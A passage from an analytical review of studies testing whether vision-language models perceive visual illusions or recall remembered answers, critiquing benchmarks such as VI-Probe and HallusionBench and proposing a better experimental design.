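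Their test, GVIL, has 100 images and 1,600 questions based on 16 illusions. One task paired each illusion with a plain version that contained no illusion. A model first had to recognize that the two objects in the plain version were the same. If it then answered "different" for the illusion, its answer counted as humanlike, and if it answered "same", as free of illusion. The models of the time often failed the first check. Larger models gave humanlike answers more often. GVIL was not designed to establish whether a model that answered "same" for the illusion had measured the objects or remembered the illusion.

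Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HALLUSIONBENCH*, counted an answer as correct if it was true of the picture shown. They edited many of the pictures so that the right answer changed. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, was right about every version of the picture on only 31.42% of questions, compared with 15.6% for random answers. Those scores also cover charts, maps and videos. GPT-4V could name the famous illusions but answered wrongly about the edited versions, and Guan and colleagues suggested that it was relying on memory.

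They also attributed an error to a model's prior knowledge if the model was right about the original picture and gave the same answer about the edited one. But a model that failed to detect the edit would also repeat its answer, so this rule misclassifies some failures of vision as effects of prior knowledge.

Shahgir and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it chose the right description from several. They tried to limit the influence of memory by discarding any picture that GPT-4V could already describe accurately. On the rest, GPT-4V scored 62.99%, and three people, deciding by majority vote, scored 91.03%. But GPT-4V did better than people on illusions of size (69.57% to 63.04%) and colour (82.61% to 60.87%). People presumably lost points there by judging by how things looked. GPT-4V may have measured better than they did, or it may have learned that things in such figures are usually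 the same. The filter doesn't rule out the second possibility, since a model can fail to describe a picture properly and still associate its general layout with the answer "the same".

### Ducks that are only ducks

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested models on fake illusions, made by removing the trick from ten famous figures. In one, the shafts of the Müller-Lyer arrows, which are equal in the original, plainly differed in length. In another, a grid that normally makes people see grey blobs at its crossings had real grey blobs there. A third replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. Ullman also made simpler control images for nine of the ten figures to check that the models could answer the question at all.

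The three strongest of the eight models he tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, tended to recognize the real illusions but also described most of the fake ones as illusions. The other five did poorly on all kinds of image, so their answers reveal little about memory.

The three strongest models also described some of the control images as illusions, which Ullman had not expected. This makes the cause less clear, because the question alone may have prompted the remembered answer. A plain drawing of straight lines does not look much like a famous figure, but people seldom ask "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" about anything except an illusion.

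When Ullman began each question with "In the following visual illusion", the three models described all or nearly all of the fake illusions as illusions and did much worse on the controls. This is weaker evidence about vision, because the user falsely calls the picture an illusion. A model might detect the longer arrow and still defer to the user.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IllusionBench+*, found that most VLMs understood images better when they first had to describe the illusion and its cause. The two results are compatible if most test images are real illusions, because expecting an illusion then usually helps.

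Ullman tested no people and assumed that they would get everything right. He scored the models' answers himself, and for real illusions he gave credit both to models that fell for the illusion and to models that explained it. The lack of human participants probably matters little for the main result, since few people would doubt that his picture of a duck shows a duck. The small size of the test matters more. With only one fake per illusion, a single answer moves a model's score by ten percentage points, and the test can't show how much an image must change before a model stops giving the standard answer.

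### VI-Probe

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, VI-Probe, which covers 27 illusions: 11 of size or length, seven of brightness or colour, and nine of orientation. A program draws each original figure and ten changed versions, in which the remembered answer is wrong by varying amounts. In the changed Ebbinghaus figures, for example, the central circles really differ in size. The program also draws control versions of all these images without the inducers.

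The researchers asked 15 models two opposite questions about each picture, such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and "Are the two circles different in size?" Let *a* be the answer to the first question and *a*′ the answer to the second, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". They then calculated four measures:

- Polarity-flip consistency (PFC) is the share of pictures for which *a*′ = 1 − *a*, so that the two answers agree with each other.
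- Polarity-flip accuracy (PFA) is the share for which both answers are correct.
- "Coherent but wrong" is PFC − PFA, the share for which the answers agree with each other and both are wrong.
- The template fixation index (TFI) is 1 − PFC, the share for which the model gives the same answer to opposite questions.

GPT-5's answers were consistent for 92.32% of pictures (61.24% correct and 31.08% coherent but wrong). Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, gave the same answer to both questions 46.82% of the time, so its errors may have little to do with vision. High consistency shows only that a model handles the wording of the questions, since a model could be perfectly consistent without using the picture.

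To measure how much the famous layout matters, Sun and colleagues compared two falls in accuracy. They called the result the illusion multiplier:

R = |original illusions − changed illusions| / (|original controls − changed controls| + 0.001)

Each term is the share of pictures for which both answers were correct, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell 87.27 points, from 91.72% on original illusions to 4.45% on changed ones. On controls it fell 44.31 points, from 96.55% to 52.24%. Its multiplier is therefore 87.27 / 44.31, or 1.97.

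| | Original illusions | Changed illusions | Original controls | Changed controls | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

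Sun and colleagues use the multiplier to identify three kinds of failure. They interpret a value well above 1, such as GPT-5's, as *memory override*, in which the model gives the remembered answer instead of what is in the picture. They interpret a value of about 1, such as Claude Opus 4.1's, as *competition* between memory and perception. They interpret values below 1, which all the Qwen models had, as a sign of weak visual processing.

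### What the multiplier leaves out

GPT-5 misjudged nearly half of the changed controls. These had no inducers to trigger a memory, so much of its trouble with changed figures must have another cause. The differences may have been too small, or it may tend to answer "equal" when unsure. The multiplier is meant to allow for this, but a ratio of 1.97 doesn't explain how the inducers affect the answers. Surrounding circles might make a small difference harder to detect. A model that answers "equal" whenever it detects no difference would then do well on the originals and badly on the changed figures, without remembering anything.

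A multiplier of 1 is even less informative. It would be expected if the inducers had no effect on how far accuracy falls, but several other explanations also fit. With the inducers present, Claude Opus 4.1 did 21.0 points worse on original figures and 21.6 points worse on changed ones. Remembering that the circles are equal should help with the originals, so the similar losses suggest one of those other explanations, that the inducers simply made the comparison harder.

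Sun and colleagues assign Qwen3-VL-32B and Claude Opus 4.1 to different kinds of failure, although the two models have almost the same multiplier (0.96 and 1.01). Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a multiplier of 0.13, lost 8 points of accuracy on illusions and 64 on controls, yet they describe the two declines as almost equal. Its drop on illusions was small largely because it already did badly on the original illusions.

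The formula also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a score rose or fell. GPT-4o-mini scored 19.83% on original size illusions and 66.94% on changed ones. Dividing this rise of 47.11 points by a fall of 40.90 points on the controls gives a multiplier of 1.15, which makes the model look as if it had relied on memory.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also did slightly better on changed illusions than on originals, and Sun and colleagues conclude that it relies on the current picture rather than memory. Its results for the Ebbinghaus figure suggest otherwise. It judged 96% of the changed figures correctly but none of the originals, so it evidently called the circles different whether or not they were. It may have been fooled by the illusion, as people are, or it may have tended to answer "different" for such figures.

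A model's two illusion scores are more informative when added together. A model that ignores the picture and answers every pair of questions consistently will be right about either the originals or the changed versions, so its scores should total about 100%. GPT-5's total is 96%. All 15 models total less than 100% on illusions, while 14 of them total more than 100% on controls. Contradictory answers also lower the total, so some models may have detected more than their scores reflect. Even so, the inducers seem to have removed most of the evidence that these models were comparing anything.

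A program that always answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to its opposite would score close to GPT-5 on the illusions. The remembered answer to the first question is "yes" for 25 of the 27 illusions, so if every illusion counts equally, the program gets 93% of the originals and 7% of the changed versions right. GPT-5 got 92% and 4%. But GPT-5 did not answer this way everywhere, because it got 52% of the changed controls right.

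### Evidence that GPT-5 was remembering

Results for single illusions are stronger evidence of memory than the multiplier is. On the Ebbinghaus figure, GPT-5 judged 83% of the changed controls correctly, so it could usually detect the difference between two plain circles. With the surrounding circles present, it judged none of the changed figures correctly. An inability to detect small differences can't explain this, though visual clutter from the surrounding circles still could.

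Sun and colleagues also removed the central circles and left only the surroundings. GPT-5 still answered every time that the two central circles were the same size. The Claude models scored zero here, but the format allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model that answered "no" to both questions because the circles were missing would also score zero.

The same test is less convincing for the Müller-Lyer figure. Even without the shafts, the arrowheads mark where the shafts would end, so a model could compare the gaps between the arrowheads and correctly find them equal.

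Testing changes of different sizes should help show whether the errors come from memory or clutter. A model that compares the circles should do better as they become more unequal, while one that recalls the explanation should keep answering "equal". GPT-5's accuracy on changed illusions stayed between 0% and 5% as the change grew, even past the point where about 95% of people noticed it. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy rose from 22% to 40%. GPT-5's flat result is what we would expect if it relied on memory. Clutter could explain the result only if it hid even large differences.

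But accuracy on the controls fell as the change grew stronger, from 70% to 25% for GPT-5 and from 70% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.1. A larger difference between two plain circles ought to be easier to detect, and Sun and colleagues don't explain why it wasn't. Perhaps their scale of strength doesn't simply measure the size of the difference. They also describe the gap between GPT-5's accuracy on controls and on illusions as constant at about 62 points, which is impossible if its accuracy on controls fell to 25%. Until someone explains these figures, the results for single illusions are better evidence.

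Sun and colleagues then told the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge "exclusively on direct visual perception of the image". GPT-5's accuracy on changed size illusions rose from 1.98% to 65.95%, which they take as proof that it could see the differences once it stopped relying on memory. But its accuracy on the originals, where the figures are equal, fell from 98.35% to 14.05%. The two scores total 80%, less than the 100% it would get by always answering "equal", so there is still no sign that it could tell equal from unequal.

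GPT-5 still got every original control right under the instruction, so it was not answering "different" to everything. The model may have interpreted "visual perception" as how the figures look. In that case, its answers could reflect either susceptibility to the illusions or a memory of how people see them. Studies that ask separately how figures look and what they are actually like are better suited to finding out.

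Why would training produce such a strong habit? *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) blames an imbalance in the training data: nearly every illusion-like image that models meet in training is a real illusion. A short calculation shows how this could mislead even a model that does detect a difference. Suppose 99 out of every 100 Ebbinghaus-like figures have equal circles, and that what the model registers in a new figure is 20 times as likely if the circles differ as if they are equal. Then

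odds that the circles differ = (1/99) × 20 ≈ 0.2

which is a probability of about 17%, and "equal" is still the better bet. For a difference that anyone can see, the evidence might be 10,000 times as likely if the circles differ, and the odds would then be about 100 to 1 in favour of "different". A model that still answers "equal" either hasn't registered how strong the evidence is or doesn't use it.

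### Removing the familiar layout

If recognizing the figure causes the errors, making it unrecognizable should help. Several teams tried this for a 2026 competition based on VI-Probe, whose rules banned training or fine-tuning a model (DataCV Workshop, 2026). *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry, a program that altered the picture for most kinds of illusion before sending it to Claude Opus 4.6. For the Ebbinghaus figure, the program kept only the orange central circles, flipped the left half of the picture, and laid it over the right half. If the circles differed in size, a ring appeared around the smaller one, and the model only had to report whether there was a ring.

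Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than any model in VI-Probe, but without this help it scored only 62.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the full method it scored 98.41%. Both scores are supposed to come from the same 63 pictures, but the lower score and the other baselines fit a set of 51 better. On the full test of 630 pictures, the method scored 98.57% on originals and 82.38% on changed figures.

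Zha and colleagues conclude that altering the pictures forced the model to compare what it saw instead of recalling the answer. The model could answer correctly once the layout was gone and the difference was easy to detect. But the program had already found the circles and lined them up, so the model no longer had to compare them as a person would. For some illusions, the prompts also favoured one answer. The Müller-Lyer prompt, which the team used without altering the picture, told the model to answer "not equal" only "if the difference is truly dramatic". This wording helps with the original illusions and hurts with subtly changed versions.

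It is also unclear how much the altered pictures contributed. The largest reported gain on the full test, 17.38 points, came when the team added the special prompts and a majority vote over five answers at the same time, so nobody can tell which one helped.

VI-Probe also tested a milder kind of help, which overlaid alignment marks or grids on the figure and left the inducers in place. On size illusions, these marks raised accuracy on the original figures for 13 of the 15 models and lowered it on the changed figures for 13. If the marks had helped the models measure, accuracy should have risen on both. Instead, the marks seem to have made the models more likely to answer "equal", perhaps because such marks often appear in explanations of illusions.

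*Beyond Shortcuts* (2026) lists lower scores for nine teams in the same competition, presumably from a different stage. The best was 71.67%. One team scored 83.33% on original figures but only 34.76% on changed ones, a gap that an overall score of 59.05% would not show.

Memory may also explain good results on moving illusions. Ohira, Hirasawa and Komachi (2026) report in *Can Video LLMs See Through Illusions?* that some video models resisted illusions better than people do. To show that those models were using the video, researchers would need versions of the illusions in which the standard answer is wrong. None of these illusion tests includes a model released in the second half of 2026, so it is unknown how often the newest models answer from memory.

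### Right answers without a picture

Models can also answer from memory in tests that have nothing to do with illusions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about pictures without supplying them. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call this a *mirage*. In six widely used tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images.

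That percentage includes lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that normally scores 50% would keep half its accuracy by choosing at random. But guessing can't explain another of their results. They trained a small language model, which could not process images, on the text of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it outperformed every leading VLM and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must have contained strong clues to the answers.

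In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found instead that the accuracy of seven open models on three other tests fell almost to chance without images. The two findings are compatible because the wording of some tests contains more clues to the answers than the wording of others. A question that asks only whether a picture contains a baseball glove provides few clues.

Models that were given the picture did not always check the relevant part of it. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the object in question, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered that it was present 90% of the time, compared with 96% for the intact picture. The black shape may have revealed what the object was, and covering a whole rectangle around it reduced the figure to 74%. In a stricter version, they replaced the object with something unrelated, and six models still answered that the original object was present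 between 27% and 63% of the time. The models were apparently relying on the rest of the scene, much as GPT-5 seems to have relied on the circles around the ones it was supposed to compare.

An obvious check is to ask each question with and without the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers as mirage-like, then tests whether a probe can predict the label from the model's activations. The paper treats the label only as a proxy, because a model may use the picture and still give the same answer it gives without it. Changing the figure therefore gives better evidence than removing it, because a changed figure requires a different answer.

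Training can reduce mirages. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten base models to decline when the image was blank or didn't match the question. Their mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but they also refused some questions when the image was valid. Mirages on blank images disappeared. The remaining mirages occurred when the image was wrong but of the right general kind. Such images, like fake illusions, resemble what the model expects.

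## Asking how a figure looks and how it is

Sun and colleagues' instruction used the ambiguous phrase "direct visual perception". Two studies avoid this ambiguity by asking separately how the same figures look and how they are. In the first, from 2025, models often gave the right pair of answers, but they would have given the same pair if the figure had been different. In the second, from November 2026, newer models switched almost perfectly between saying how a figure looks and how it is, though it is still unclear how.

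### A correct pair of answers

Shinozaki and colleagues explained the distinction to the models. In one prompt, they asked for the features a figure really has, however it appears. In the other, they asked the model to answer as it sees the figure, whatever it thinks the features really are. They then asked a question such as "Which red circle is bigger?" or "Which red circle appears bigger?", with three options: the left one, the right one, or both the same.

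They drew two genuine versions of each illusion, a matching fake for each version, and a control image for every genuine and fake figure. They had dropped the Ponzo illusion, so this made 112 images of 14 illusions: 28 genuine, 28 fake and 56 controls. If the small neighbours surround the left-hand circle, the correct answers for the Ebbinghaus figures are as follows.

| | Which is bigger? | Which appears bigger? |
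|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusion | The same | Left |
| Fake illusion | Left | Left |
| Control for the genuine illusion | The same | The same |
| Control for the fake illusion | Left | Left |

GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions (75.0%). People scored 62.5%, Claude 3.5 scored 60.7%, and two sizes of the open model LLaVA-NeXT scored 0% and 7.1%.

GPT-4o outscored people, but the human score of 62.5% is a share of figures (10 of 16), not of people, because Shinozaki and colleagues took the most common answer among their 52 participants as the human answer. The human answers about looks could not be wrong, because the researchers had dropped the one figure that did not mislead the majority. On the remaining 37.5% of figures, the illusion fooled most people, as it should fool anyone without a measuring instrument, and they gave the apparent property when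 asked for the actual one. This happened especially often with colour illusions.

### What the fakes change

GPT-4o had answered both questions correctly for 21 genuine illusions. Shinozaki and colleagues next scored it on the matching fakes, and it answered both correctly for only three (14.3%). For another 17, it was right about how the figure looked but wrong about the facts. People got every fake right. Claude 3.5 got none of its 17 fakes entirely right, and for 16 of them it too was wrong only about the facts.

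This result means the earlier correct answers don't show that the models can tell how a figure looks from how it is. In the fake Ebbinghaus figure the left circle really is bigger, but the typical answers were still that it appears bigger and that the two circles are the same size. If a model's answer about size doesn't change when the sizes do, the sizes can't have determined it. "The same" was right for the genuine figures because the standard explanation is true of all of them. GPT-4o's correct answers about looks are no better as evidence, since the left circle appears bigger in both figures and one remembered answer fits both.

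The figure of 14.3% exaggerates GPT-4o's failure a little. It excludes the fakes for the seven genuine illusions that GPT-4o got wrong, while the human score of 100% covers all the fakes that people saw. But even if GPT-4o had got all seven excluded fakes right, its total would have been 10 of 28, or 36%.

The controls for the fakes, which are plain drawings without the inducers, complicate the explanation. GPT-4o got 52.4% of them entirely right, much better than it did with the inducers present. Claude 3.5 got only 11.8% entirely right. On the other 88.2%, it correctly answered which circle looked bigger but was wrong about the actual sizes. It apparently detected the difference but answered that it wasn't real, even though the drawings contained no famous figure that could have prompted that answer.

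The wording of the question may have prompted it instead, since asking a model to disregard appearances suggests that they are misleading. Shinozaki and colleagues propose that models may lean towards answering "the same", and acknowledge having no independent evidence that the models understand the difference between "appears" and "is". Memory of famous figures is therefore a good explanation of many of GPT-4o's errors, but a doubtful one for Claude 3.5.

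### Eight levels of instruction

Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Anthropic had announced Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5*, 2026), and Haiku 5.5 followed on 7 October. Each model answered with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) off and on. "Off" meant the lowest available setting, and users can't turn Haiku's reasoning off completely (Willison, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, 2026).

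The test covers 25 illusions, each in three versions. The normal version is the illusion itself, and the control version has no inducers or has them in a form that shouldn't produce the effect. The third version is called reversed. For thirteen of the illusions, the model chooses a side or direction, and the inducers in the reversed version favour the other answer. In the Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the small neighbours move to the other circle. For the other twelve, the model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether some lines look parallel, and the reversed version is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer. Watanabe drew each version four times with different colours, sizes and positions, for 300 images in total.

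Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction.

| Level | What the model learns before the question | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact that contradicts the illusion, such as that the line that should look shorter is really longer | Looks |
| 0 | Nothing | Looks |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances | Looks |
| 2 | Nothing | Physical fact |
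| 3 | That the figure is an illusion | Looks |
| 4 | What kind of illusion it is | Looks |
| 5 | The illusion's name | Looks |
| 6 | The true answer | Looks |

For the yes-or-no questions, the false fact could only favour the illusion, so Watanabe reports those answers separately. Each level had three wordings, and the model answered each 16 times. That makes 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each model and setting, or 460,800 in all.

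### Direction and stimulus effect

The raw share of illusion answers is a poor measure here. At level 6, Watanabe tells the model that the two lines are the same length and adds, "Even so, which line looks longer?" This wording encourages the model to name a line. A model that habitually answers "top" would then seem to have the illusion whenever the top line should look longer.

The *direction measure*, D, deals with such habits. It counts only the answers that name a side:

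D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

Watanabe pools the normal and reversed images, so a model that always answers "top" names the illusion side half the time and gets a D of 0.5. After hearing the truth about the Ebbinghaus figure, Haiku with thinking had a D of 0.93. Of every 100 answers that named a circle, 93 chose the one with small neighbours and 7 chose the other:

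93 / (93 + 7) = 0.93

With thinking turned off, Haiku's D for the same figure was 0.64. Sonnet's was 1.00 in both settings. D excludes answers of "same", so a high value can be based on very few answers. Watanabe marks the cases where fewer than 10% of answers named a side.

Yes-or-no illusions need a different measure, because a model that recognizes the figure may answer "yes, it moves" even when nothing in the picture would make it seem to move. The *stimulus effect*, Δ, subtracts the rate of such answers on the controls:

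Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share on controls

In the Hering illusion, straight lines seem to bend where they cross a burst of radiating lines. At level 0, Sonnet with thinking gave the illusion answer for about 93% of the illusion images and almost none of the controls, a difference (Δ) of 0.93. In the Ouchi pattern, a patch of small blocks seems to drift against blocks that run the other way. The model gave the illusion answer for practically all the illusion images and controls, so Δ was 0.

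### What the newer models answered

The figures for D are averages over the thirteen illusions with a choice of sides.

| | Haiku, thinking off | Haiku, thinking on | Sonnet, thinking off | Sonnet, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers about looks, after hearing the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| D, after hearing the truth | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
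| Illusions with a clear effect of the stimulus, after hearing the truth | 6 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Real 10% differences reported correctly in controls | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The models almost never gave the illusion answer when Watanabe asked for the physical fact, but they gave it again when asked how the figure looked. Telling them that the figure was an illusion, naming the illusion, and stating the truth did not reduce these answers. Only a warning not to be fooled did, most strongly when the models were thinking, perhaps because the warning makes "which looks longer?" sound like a question about actual length.

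When the inducers were moved to the other side, the illusion answers also switched sides, except with Haiku at its lowest thinking setting, whose choices were close to chance. Remembering the usual drawing and its usual side would not have been enough to produce this switch.

For five figures, however, the models gave the illusion answer for the controls too. The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that looks like a spiral because of a twisted pattern. The models called it a spiral even without that pattern. They also reported movement in the controls for the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, which both seem to move. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs seem to mark the corners of a triangle that isn't drawn. When Watanabe turned the notches outward, the models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of answers. Sonnet with thinking reported one in only about half of its answers about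 the genuine figure.

The fifth is the rotating snakes. In 92–100% of answers, the models said that the control was rotating, though people don't see it move. On the illusion itself, Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people should see (D = 0.99 at level 0), while Haiku named the same direction whichever way the pattern ran. So Sonnet was using some detail of the pattern to choose a direction.

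### Why the two studies do not show a trend

The studies test different things, so they don't support the conclusion that models confused looks with facts in 2025 and had learned to separate them by late 2026.

| | Shinozaki and colleagues | Watanabe |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, two LLaVA-NeXT models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| Famous layouts with a real difference | 28 fakes | None |
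| Reversed inducers | None | All 25 illusions |
| Main score | Both answers correct | Direction among side answers, or difference from controls |
| Human participants | 52 | None |

The second row matters most. Watanabe put real differences only into control images, so whenever the inducers were present, the true answer to which side was longer, larger or lighter was "same". A model that gave that answer to every factual question about a famous figure would get them all right. The older models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were already right about the facts for 89% and 93% of the genuine illusions, but failed on the fakes. Nobody has reported how Sonnet 5.5 does on fakes such as Ullman's or those of Shinozaki and colleagues.

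The two studies' scores on plain drawings with real differences are not directly comparable. The newer study's 77–100% counts only the question about looks, while the older study's 52.4% and 11.8% required both answers to be right. On looks alone, GPT-4o was right about 90% of the drawings in the older study, and Claude 3.5 was right about all of them. This comparison is still rough, because the size of the differences and the wording also changed between the studies. The newer models may well be better at telling looks from facts, but testing that would require giving old and new models the same fakes.

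### Knowing the truth and still seeing the illusion

The persistence of illusions has long been important in arguments about human vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* gives the Müller-Lyer figure as the classic case, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The usual conclusion is that vision is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning it can't draw on everything the person knows. According to McCauley and Henrich's *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (2006), the philosopher Jerry Fodor consistently used this persistence as a main form of evidence for encapsulation.

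The argument has limits even for people. McCauley and Henrich describe a 1966 study of seventeen cultures, in some of which most people were virtually immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion. What people see in their first two decades apparently affects how strong the illusion becomes, so years of different experience may prevent an illusion that learning a fact doesn't remove. For a model, the nearest equivalent of learning a fact is a sentence in the prompt, and the nearest equivalent of those years of experience is further training. Watanabe tested only the prompt sentence.

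The illusion persisted in the models' answers too, but this is weaker evidence than it is in people. The question at level 6 was about how the lines look, which their true length doesn't settle. Someone who had only read about the Müller-Lyer figure would also say that the lines are equal and that one looks longer. Persistence would be stronger evidence if the illusion also affected answers about the lines' actual lengths, but almost none of it remained in Sonnet's answers about those.

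The false statements at level −1 are a better test. Watanabe told the models that the side the illusion makes look smaller was slightly larger, and then asked which side looked larger. On control images, Sonnet mostly named the side it had been told was larger. On illusion images, it mostly named the other side, which the inducers make look larger. Something about the illusion images outweighed the false statement. It could be how the model processed the lines or what it knew about the figure.

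### Two explanations

Watanabe leaves two explanations open. The first is that the inducers change the model's internal estimate of size, colour or angle, and the model uses the changed estimate when asked how the figure looks. This would be an illusion-like visual state, though whether it would involve any experience is a further question. The second is that the model has learned how people describe such figures. It would then identify the arrangement, find the circle with small neighbours, and give the answer people give.

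Swapping the large and small surrounding circles in an Ebbinghaus figure rules out that a model is reciting "the left one", but the model could still be applying the rule that a circle among small ones looks bigger. New drawings don't rule that out either, because the rule applies to any Ebbinghaus figure.

Several results suggest that the models rely on learned descriptions of illusions. They reported illusions in five kinds of control that should not produce them. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of their reasoning began with the name of the illusion and its typical answer. Thinking also raised Haiku's average D at level 0 from 0.54 to 0.79. That would be odd if the effect arose early in visual processing, though more thinking might also help a model use what it has registered.

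The near-perfect answers about facts also suggest that the models recognize the figures. If the neighbouring circles had distorted a model's only estimate of size, the distortion should have affected its answers about actual size, as it did for people on more than a third of the figures used by Shinozaki and colleagues. To answer "same" correctly, the model would have to hold a second, undistorted estimate or recognize the figure and correct for the distortion. Recognition seems the simpler explanation, and a model that recognizes the figure can also answer the question about looks without a distorted estimate.

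The Ponzo illusion is harder to explain on either account. It is about as famous as the Müller-Lyer, but Sonnet's D for it was between 0.46 and 0.50 at levels 0 and 6. A model should have scored close to 1 if it applied the textbook rule or if the converging lines had changed its estimate of length. A model that answered "the upper line looks longer" regardless of the drawing would score about 0.5. The drawings also weren't tested on people and may not mislead them much, as was true of the Ponzo figure drawn by Shinozaki and colleagues.

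People's answers about how a figure looks may not always describe how it appears to them. Linton (2025) argues in *Five Illusions Challenge Our Understanding* that some effects of lighting and surroundings change how we interpret a patch's shade, not how the patch looks. In one demonstration, the viewer's interpretation changes with the surroundings, but Linton maintains that the patch does not appear to change. If that is right, a model could match people's answers for some illusions without matching anything about how the figures look to them.

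### An illusion that no model could name

Models can't repeat a learned description of a figure they don't recognize. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) used a short sloping line inside a circle, with a column of eleven dots some way to its right. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but only 6 of 131 people chose that dot. Their average choice fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top. The four VLMs asked to name the figure failed in all 80 attempts, although three of them could usually name classic illusions.

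The researchers asked for the dot's position from the top (Q₁) and, separately, from the bottom (Q₂), and combined the answers:

illusion index = ((Q₁ − 1) + (11 − Q₂)) / 2

A correct observer scores 0. People averaged 4.15, and five VLMs scored 4.91, 4.95, 5.17, 6.04 and 7.78. All five models erred in the same direction as people, but they could not have erred in the other direction because the correct dot was at the top of the column. A model that always chose the middle dot, regardless of the line, would score ((6 − 1) + (11 − 6)) / 2 = 5, close to three of the five results. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future figures have the correct dot in the middle of the column, which would expose this kind of guessing.

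Here, stating the truth did change the answer. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL-32B that the first dot was correct and then asked for its own independent visual estimate, its average answer moved from 5.45 to 1.35. Naming the illusion or telling the model to ignore prior knowledge changed little. The result probably differs from that of the Claude models because the questions differ. Where a line would hit is a matter of fact, so a stated fact can answer it, while the answer to "which looks longer?" can differ from the stated fact.

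Watanabe and colleagues also fitted probes to Qwen's vision encoder and recovered the line's angle to within about 2° and the correct dot to within about 0.6 of a position. They conclude that the encoder passes on accurate information and that the error arises later, in the language model. The accurate angle makes it unlikely that the encoder lost the information. But they fitted the probes to figures with the illusion, using the true answers as labels. If the encoder represented every such line as flatter than it is, a probe could learn to correct for that. To detect a distortion, researchers would need to fit the probe to figures without the illusion and then apply it to figures that have the illusion.

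### A design that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would first find out whether a real difference can cancel the illusion. Suppose that small neighbours make a circle look 5% bigger. If someone draws that circle 5% smaller than the other, the two should look equal, and if it is 10% smaller, it should look smaller. Let *r* be the real difference in per cent, *b* the shift that the neighbours cause, and σ the typical random error in comparing the circles. Someone who has to choose one circle will pick the one with small neighbours with probability

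P = Φ((*r* + *b*) / σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With *b* = 5 and σ = 3, P is about 95% when the circles are equal, 50% when *r* is −5, and 5% when *r* is −10. A model that only repeats the usual description would go on choosing the same circle throughout. Asking about both looks and facts at each value of *r* gives these predictions.

| How the model answers | "Which looks bigger?" | "Which is bigger?" |
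|---|---|---|
| From one distorted estimate of size | Choice switches at *r* = −5 | Choice switches at *r* = −5 |
| From the standard description | The circle with small neighbours at every *r* | "The same" at every *r*, or no consistent choice if it has to pick a circle |
| From separate estimates of looks and fact | Choice switches at *r* = −5 | Choice switches at *r* = 0 |

This would take little new work. Watanabe has released the code that draws the figures, and it accepts different sizes and arrangements. The 10% differences now used only in the controls could also be added to the illusions.

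Even with cancellation, a model could produce the human answer by measuring the circles accurately and applying the learned fact that people overestimate one of them by about 5%. A second stage would therefore need unfamiliar figures. Researchers would draw many of these, measure how strongly each one misleads people, and ask a language model to predict the effect from a written description. They would keep only the figures for which its predictions are wrong. If a VLM shown those figures made the same errors as people, in the same order of strength, it would probably not be relying on what it had learned about how people describe illusions. It could still have learned general habits of human judgement, which Watanabe and colleagues suggest VLMs absorb from captions and labels in which people report what they saw. In that case, there would be no clear distinction between a learned description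 and an illusion-like state.

In the third stage, researchers would look for the distortion inside the model. They would train a probe to estimate size from the model's activations for plain circles, then apply it to circles with neighbours. If the estimate shifted in the vision encoder, before the language model had processed the question, then what the model had learned to say about illusions could not have caused the shift. Changing the activations along the probe's direction should then change the model's answer about how large the circle looks.

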